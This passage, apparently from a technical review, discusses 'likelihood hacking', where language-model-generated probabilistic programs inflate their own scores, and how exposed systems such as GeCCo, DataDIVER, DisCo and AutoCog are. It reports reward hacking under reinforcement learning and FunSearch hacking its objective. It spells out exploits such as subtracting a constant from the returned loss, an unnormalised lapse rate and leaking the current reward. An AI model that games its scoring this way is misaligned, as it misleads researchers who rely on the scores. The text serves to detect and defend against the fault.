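Karwowski and colleagues argue that the first and fifth obstacles are easy to remove. Improper priors have no valid marginal likelihood, so modellers would replace them with wide proper ones. Stan has no general operator for mixtures, so people write them with `target +=`, but a safe operator would be simple to add, and the formal language already has one. These changes would add 204 models and bring the total to 925, or 79.5%.

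This projection is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each model has only the obstacle named in its label. The prompt's example of an incompatible model is a mixture whose two means also have no priors, yet the sample answer mentions only the mixture. A model labelled for its flat priors could likewise contain a hand-written likelihood that SafeStan would still reject. Replacing a flat prior also changes the model, and log Z depends heavily on the prior's width, so someone has to choose that width carefully.

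### Hidden Markov, survival and capture-recapture models

Many of the remaining models are valid, with a total mass of exactly 1, but the compiler can't verify this. Stan's samplers need continuous unknowns. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) explains that a Stan program can't declare a discrete unknown, and that removing one by averaging over its values is mostly the user's job. Users add the result with `target +=`.

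Hidden Markov models are a common case. For example, an animal might switch between resting and feeding while a sensor records only its speed. Over 100 time steps, the two states can occur in about 10³⁰ possible sequences. The *forward algorithm* sums over all of them efficiently by carrying one running total per state from each step to the next. The result is a true probability of the speeds, but the program adds it to the score with a banned statement.

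In a capture-recapture study, ecologists mark animals and record which ones they see again. Suppose a marked animal survives each year with probability 0.8, and a living animal is seen with probability 0.5. An animal that nobody sees again may have died or may have been missed, so the program has to add up both possibilities. Over two years the four possible records have these probabilities:

| Seen in year 1 | Seen in year 2 | Probability |
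|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| Yes | No | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 |
| No | No | 0.44 |

They sum to 1, so the model is normalised. SafeStan rejects the usual Stan program for it all the same.

The same rule affects survival models for a different reason. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that death comes later. The program must score the probability of surviving past that date instead of a density at a particular time, and Stan users often add the logarithm of that probability with `target +=`. Topic models, models of unreliable raters, some models of reaction times and some financial time series are also excluded.

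One example from Baudart and colleagues is a harder case. It adds −½ times the squared differences between neighbouring values, a common way to make adjacent regions on a map similar. Adding the same number to every region leaves this term unchanged, so the prior is improper on its own. Modellers often fix that with a second line that keeps the sum of the values near zero, but SafeStan also forbids this line because it puts a distribution on a sum. Even with both lines the prior isn't normalised, so rejecting the model would be correct, although the posterior most users of such maps want is fine.

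Adding trusted building blocks to the language, such as a built-in distribution for hidden Markov models, would let the checker accept valid models it now rejects. Someone has to write each block and check that it is normalised, but only once. Some of the exclusions are specific to Stan. PyMC allows discrete unknowns and already has built-in distributions for mixtures and censored data, so a comparably strict checker for a language like PyMC would exclude fewer models.

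### Do trusted modellers need these limits?

Karwowski and colleagues think that bans on free score terms and on using a measurement twice are justified when a program writer is optimising against the score, but "unnecessarily restrictive for trusted modellers". They accept that free score terms can express expert knowledge, and that there may be good reason to use one measurement twice in a hierarchical model. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) makes a more positive case for this freedom, calling it very convenient and flexible to write a model as an unnormalised joint distribution.

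This is right for someone who wants only the posterior, because a constant factor cancels, but less convincing for someone who compares models by log Z. The introduction to the likelihood hacking paper claims that human scientists "would never employ such constructs", but the paper itself lists legitimate uses for them, and 16.3% of official Stan examples add to the score directly. PyMC's documentation contains a model whose log Z is 2.76 nats too high, though nobody was trying to cheat. How the score is used therefore matters more than who wrote the program. A trusted statistician who ranks models by marginal likelihood also needs normalised programs, though a warning would usually be enough.

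An automated search needs a firm rule because it can learn to exploit any exception, but a firm rule can also exclude valid models. A statistician whose survival model fails the check can switch the check off, whereas a search confined to SafeStan will return the best model that SafeStan can express. If many patients in the data outlived the study, that may be a normalised model that wrongly treats the end of the study as their date of death.

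## How exposed are the systems that already automate scientific modelling?

Some of these systems let a generated program report its own likelihood, but they optimise that number much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Karwowski and colleagues write that earlier systems evaluate generated programs without optimising them adversarially. A system's exposure depends on who writes the formula for the probabilities, who computes the score from them, which data the score uses, and how strongly the search optimises the score.

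Much of the evidence comes from cognitive science, where researchers use language models to write programs that describe how people and animals learn and choose. The data are mostly choices among a few options. As with coin flips, a valid model of such data can't have a log-likelihood above 0.

### GeCCo's functions grade themselves

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, present a system called GeCCo. In one of its tasks, people choose between two fictitious products after seeing four expert ratings of each. GeCCo gives a language model a description of the task, some participants' choices, and a template for a Python function. In simplified form, the template works like this:

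```
total = 0
for choice in choices:
    p = ...    # the model's probability for each option
    total += np.log(p[choice])
return -total
```

The function receives the whole list of choices and returns a single number, its negative log-likelihood. The evaluator never sees the separate probabilities.

The language model writes three such functions per round. An optimiser fits each function's parameters to data that weren't in the prompt, and GeCCo ranks the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

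BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower BIC is better. BIC roughly approximates −2 log Z, with k log n replacing the penalty for flexibility that averaging would impose. The best function so far goes into the next prompt. After ten rounds, the researchers compare the best function overall with a leading published model on a third part of the data.

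A function could lower its BIC by 10 by ending with `return -total - 5`, but an innocent mistake could have a similar effect. Cognitive models often include a lapse rate ε, the share of choices that people make at random. With two options, the probability of a choice is (1 − ε)p + ε/2. If a program leaves out the factor 1 − ε, the two probabilities add up to 1 + ε. The optimiser will then raise ε as high as it can, because a higher ε raises the probability of every choice.

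On the product task, GeCCo's best model had an average log-likelihood of −15.1 over 96 choices and a BIC of 39.4. If the language model had added the faulty lapse rate, with ε limited to 0.2, the log-likelihood would have risen to at least −4.5 and the BIC would have fallen to about 23 or less, even after the penalty for the extra parameter. A valid model could also get that score, so a rule against impossible scores wouldn't catch the fault. The BIC improvement of about 17 points would also be larger than the 12.6-point lead that GeCCo's actual model had over the published one.

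The generated model's actual margin comes from its simplicity, not from a better fit or an inflated likelihood. It uses a single discount factor where the published model uses four weights, and those three extra parameters carry a penalty of 3 × log 96, or 13.7 points.

### What GeCCo's checks can detect

Rmus and colleagues report no invalid likelihoods. In the winning code they print for the four main tasks, the probabilities of the available choices add up to 1.

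On a learning task, GeCCo's model had an average loss of 26.2 nats, compared with 53.6 for Centaur, a large model of human behaviour that the researchers used to estimate how predictable people are. The gap probably reflects a weakness of Centaur on this task rather than reward hacking, because the published hand-written model also beat Centaur. That model had a BIC of 85.2. BIC is twice the loss plus a penalty that is never negative, so the model's loss was at most 42.6 nats.

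The researchers' own template for a planning task breaks the formal rule, though harmlessly. It adds 10⁻¹⁰ to each probability so that the program never takes the log of zero. With two options, the probabilities then sum to slightly more than 1, which inflates the score by about 0.00000008 nats over 400 choices.

Rmus and colleagues also ran predictive checks on the best models, using ChatGPT to convert GeCCo's functions into simulators because the functions can score choices but can't generate them. Simulation would probably expose a function that copied the recorded choices, because a simulator has none to copy. But a conversion would drop an added constant, and it might correct the faulty lapse rate without anyone noticing, since a simulator has to draw from probabilities that sum to 1. A good simulation therefore doesn't show that the original score was valid.

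Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers simulated choices from a known learning model and checked whether GeCCo could recover it. The generated model's average BIC was 78.40, and the true model's was 78.78. A badly inflated score would have been much lower than the true model's.

### CogFunSearch leaves the likelihood to the evaluator

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapts FunSearch, a program-search tool, to cognitive modelling. The resulting system, CogFunSearch, uses a language model to edit programs and keeps the high-scoring ones for further editing. Its programs outperformed the leading hand-written models on data from three species learning from rewards.

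*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes CogFunSearch's design in more detail and presents a successor, DataDIVER, that follows the same program structure and cross-validation. On each trial, a program receives the previous choice, the previous reward and its stored memory. It returns a prediction for the next choice and an updated memory. The evaluator then computes the likelihood of the choice that the person or animal made.

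DataDIVER's programs return *logits*, which are scores that can be any real numbers. The evaluator's job is then to convert them into probabilities, normally with the softmax formula:

probability of option i = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If a program adds 5 to both, the probabilities don't change, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax grow by the same factor. A program also can't copy the choice it is predicting, because that choice isn't among its inputs.

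Kasenberg and colleagues say that CogFunSearch's programs also output a probabilistic prediction of the next choice, but they don't say whether the programs return logits or finished probabilities. If a program returns finished probabilities, the evaluator has to check that they sum to 1 or divide them by their sum. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) adopted CogFunSearch's training procedure for rock-paper-scissors. Its programs take the latest moves and payoff and return a probability for each possible next move, so the same requirement applies.

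This separation of program and evaluator matters because DataDIVER runs each search for 100,000 steps, whereas a GeCCo run produces 30 programs. Its developers report final scores on people and animals whose data weren't used in the search. They also simulate choices directly from the distributions that the evaluator scores, so an error can't be lost in a translation step, as it could with GeCCo. They report no invalid likelihoods, and their best-fitting programs predict about as well as neural networks, with an average difference of 0.05 percentage points.

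The underlying search method can still exploit a weak score. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), FunSearch researcher Alex Novikov mentions the system's attempts to hack its objective. This is a good reason to keep the likelihood calculation out of the programs, although his observation doesn't concern likelihoods.

### DisCo checks which data a program uses

A program can return perfectly normalised probabilities and still cheat by using information that the participant didn't have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, designed a validator against this for their system, DisCo. It applies four rules before scoring a program:

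- Running the program twice on the same inputs must give the same predictions.
- The program can't use a choice to predict that same choice.
- Changing later data must not change an earlier prediction.
- The program can't use negative positions in a list.

The last rule prevents an easy mistake. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous choice" on the first trial can get the participant's final choice instead.

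The validator tests the third rule by corrupting later observations and rerunning the program. This takes much less computation than summing over every possible sequence of choices, and it can catch a leak that someone reading the code might miss.

As stated, the rules cover the current choice and all later data, but not the current trial's reward, which the participant receives only after choosing. In one of DisCo's tasks, the best of three options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other two 20%. Suppose a participant chooses at random and a program is given the identity of the best option. Giving it the current reward as well raises its log-likelihood by about 0.17 nats per choice. Over the 45 trials used for scoring, that lowers the BIC by 15.5 points, while DisCo's best average improvement over the standard model on this task was 5.4. The validator should therefore corrupt the current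 reward too, unless the evaluator already withholds it.

When the researchers removed the validator, the resulting models tended to violate behavioural constraints. This is the closest thing to a report of invalid likelihoods among these systems. However, a model can violate such a constraint without copying a choice or reporting probabilities that don't sum to one, so we can't infer how common either fault was. The search was also fairly small, with 200 candidates per run and no training of the language model.

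### AutoCog scores simulated behaviour

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that avoids likelihoods altogether. AutoCog also designs experiments and recruits participants online. Each of its theories is a program that returns a probability for each option. AutoCog uses these probabilities to simulate participants, then compares a summary of the simulated choices with the same summary of the real ones. This comparison involves no likelihood to which a program could add a free score term.

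The language model agents influence the score in a different way, by proposing the summaries, called metrics. Each agent defends one of two competing theories and designs an experiment and a metric on which its own theory should do better. AutoCog simulates both theories before collecting any data and normally accepts a proposal only if the metric clearly separates them. If every attempt fails this test, it uses the last proposal anyway. AutoCog then scores each theory on all the accumulated metrics, including those the rival agent proposed, which makes it harder for an agent to win by choosing a convenient metric.

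New data offer further protection. Every AutoCog experiment uses 25 new participants, and a run of five cycles includes ten experiments. A program can't have memorised choices that were made after the language model wrote it. But AutoCog also tests up to ten revisions of a theory against the experiments it has already run, so a revision can still overfit their data.

In one run, the two final theories had the same average error, 0.018, in predicting how often people chose each product. One predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the product pairs, and the other for only 20%. The researchers noticed this in a plot and preferred the second theory, in which an extra rating point matters less when the rating is already high. They preregistered a new study, which confirmed the second theory's predictions. For example, people chose the product with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58%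 of the time, where a theory without this effect predicts 50%.

*Model Discovery Agent* describes another closed-loop system from 2026, auto-psych, which studies why some sequences of coin flips look more random to people than others. Its agents propose, fit and criticise probabilistic models, then run new experiments online. Data from new participants also prevents memorisation here, but it would not prevent an inflated density if the agents wrote the code that computed the density.

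### Systems that write probabilistic programs

Li, Fox and Goodman's 2024 system is an early example of a language model writing full probabilistic programs. It feeds the best-scoring programs back into the prompt, so the model could imitate a program with an inflated score when it writes later ones.

Domke's Large Language Bayes doesn't use this feedback, but one inflated program could still dominate its weighted average. If one of 1,024 otherwise equally good programs had its score inflated by 10 nats, it would get 96% of the total weight. Karwowski and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.79% of programs from untrained language models. At that rate, a pool of 1,024 would contain about eight faulty programs, although the rate may differ for other prompts and modelling languages.

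RefineStat restricts what the language model can generate, but its diagnostics don't measure total mass, so a program with inflated mass can pass them and still improve its cross-validated score. Karwowski and colleagues also list a 2026 model-discovery framework by Wahl and colleagues among the systems that score generated programs without adversarial optimisation.

The grammar-based search that Saad and colleagues built in 2019 is safer. The designers of its small modelling language decide which components exist and how to score them, so the search can't introduce a new density or add an arbitrary term. However, it can only find models the grammar can express.

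The table compares the main systems, with the coin-flip training runs for reference.

| System | Source of the probabilities | Who computes the score | Data used for scoring | Search pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCCo | Generated function | The function computes the likelihood, and the evaluator adds the BIC penalty | Data not in the prompt | 30 programs per run |
| DataDIVER | Generated program, as logits | Evaluator | Held-out data, then new subjects | 100,000 steps per search |
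| DisCo | Generated program that has passed four rules | Evaluator | Later trials, then new participants | 200 programs per run |
| AutoCog | Generated program | Evaluator, using metrics that agents propose | New participants in every experiment | Five cycles, with up to ten attempts per revision |
| Li, Fox and Goodman | Generated probabilistic program | Engine, from the program's densities | The data being modelled | Best programs return in the next prompt |
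| Large Language Bayes | Generated probabilistic program | Engine, from the program's densities | The data being modelled | 1,024 or more programs, no feedback |
| RefineStat | Generated probabilistic program | Evaluator, from the program's densities | Each data point left out in turn | Repeated sampling guided by diagnostics |
| Saad and colleagues, 2019 | Components of a restricted language | Rules of that language | The data being modelled | Search with a prior over programs |
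| Coin-flip training | Generated PyMC program | Engine, from the program's densities | The same flips the writer was asked to model | Reinforcement learning, 800 programs per step |

Of the cognitive modelling systems, GeCCo separates the program from the evaluator least, but it runs the smallest search of those that rank programs by likelihood. DataDIVER runs a much larger search, but its programs have much less control over the score.

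### Why the fault has rarely appeared

Small searches are only part of the explanation. If GeCCo's functions were faulty as often as the untrained models' PyMC programs, a run of 30 functions would have about a 21% chance of including at least one faulty function, and five runs would have about a 70% chance. GeCCo's true fault rate is probably lower, because its prompt includes a template with a correct likelihood calculation, and ordinary Python functions have no built-in equivalent of `pm.Potential`, which adds an arbitrary term to the score. Some faults also worsen the score, so the search discards those functions.

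More importantly, none of the cognitive modelling systems in the table trains its language model to favour high scores, so one lucky exploit doesn't make the model more likely to write another in a separate run. Within a run, however, including the best program so far in the prompt can have a similar effect. Rmus and colleagues tested removing different parts of GeCCo's prompt, and removing this feedback did the most harm, with an estimated effect of 17 BIC points. Because the feedback influences what the language model writes next, a top program with an inflated score could skew the rest of the run.

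Cognitive scientists also read the programs to learn what mechanisms they describe, and an unexplained constant or a copied choice would stand out in a short function. But this protection is weakest for the highest-scoring programs. DataDIVER's best-fitting programs were nearly 13 times as complex as the hand-written models, by a standard measure of the effort needed to understand code. Kasenberg and colleagues found their simplest programs easy to understand, but often could not fully understand the more complex ones, even after a simplification step.

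Reading only the winning program also comes too late to protect the search. If a program with an inflated score led from the second round onwards, the researchers could reject it at the end, but they would still have missed legitimate programs that the search might otherwise have found.

### Changes that would increase the risk

Training a language model on GeCCo's reported scores would recreate the main conditions of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Researchers in this field already use reinforcement learning to train language models to produce verbal theories of human behaviour, as in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025). Such training doesn't have to use a self-reported likelihood, but someone could easily combine it with a template like GeCCo's.

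A small change to GeCCo's template could remove most of the risk. The function would return a probability for each option on each trial, using only earlier trials. The evaluator would then check that the probabilities sum to one and look up the probability of the actual choice. The winning functions already calculate these probabilities, so the change shouldn't exclude any of those functions.

Moving from choices to reaction times or other measurements would make evaluation harder, because softmax can normalise a short list of options but not an arbitrary density over all possible times. The evaluator could compute the density from a standard distribution's parameters, as the safer version of AutoStan does, but this would exclude some unusual models unless the researchers added suitable distributions.

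Giving agents access to the evaluation code would remove the separation between them and the scoring. Entrants in Parameter Golf had this access, and invalid scores spread there without anyone training a model to produce them. An automated laboratory that let its agents revise the scoring script would run the same risk, even if the original script was sound.

### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would develop theories about the world without acting in it, as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. Karwowski and colleagues point out that its designers would have to choose a language for those theories, and that other researchers have suggested probabilistic programming because it can express models from many sciences.

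The proposed system would be vulnerable to likelihood hacking if it wrote theories in an unrestricted language and accepted their reported likelihoods without checking them. Under Bayes' rule, adding 5 nats to a theory's log-likelihood multiplies its odds against every rival by about 148. People who relied on the system to judge whether an action was dangerous could then get a confident answer based on the wrong theory. Making the system non-agentic wouldn't prevent this. One of the coin-flip exploits appeared before any training, and a search can select a program with an inflated score without having goals.

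A restricted language or an evaluator that computes the probabilities itself would avoid this particular fault, so the fault isn't an objection to Scientist AI as a whole.

The connection to ARIA, a British government research agency, is weaker. Karwowski and colleagues cite its AI Scientists programme as an example of the growing effort to automate research, not of a system that scores theories this way. ARIA's separate Safeguarded AI programme uses mathematical models to make AI safer, which doesn't in itself require such a score. It would be exposed only if it selected models by likelihoods that the models' own code computed.
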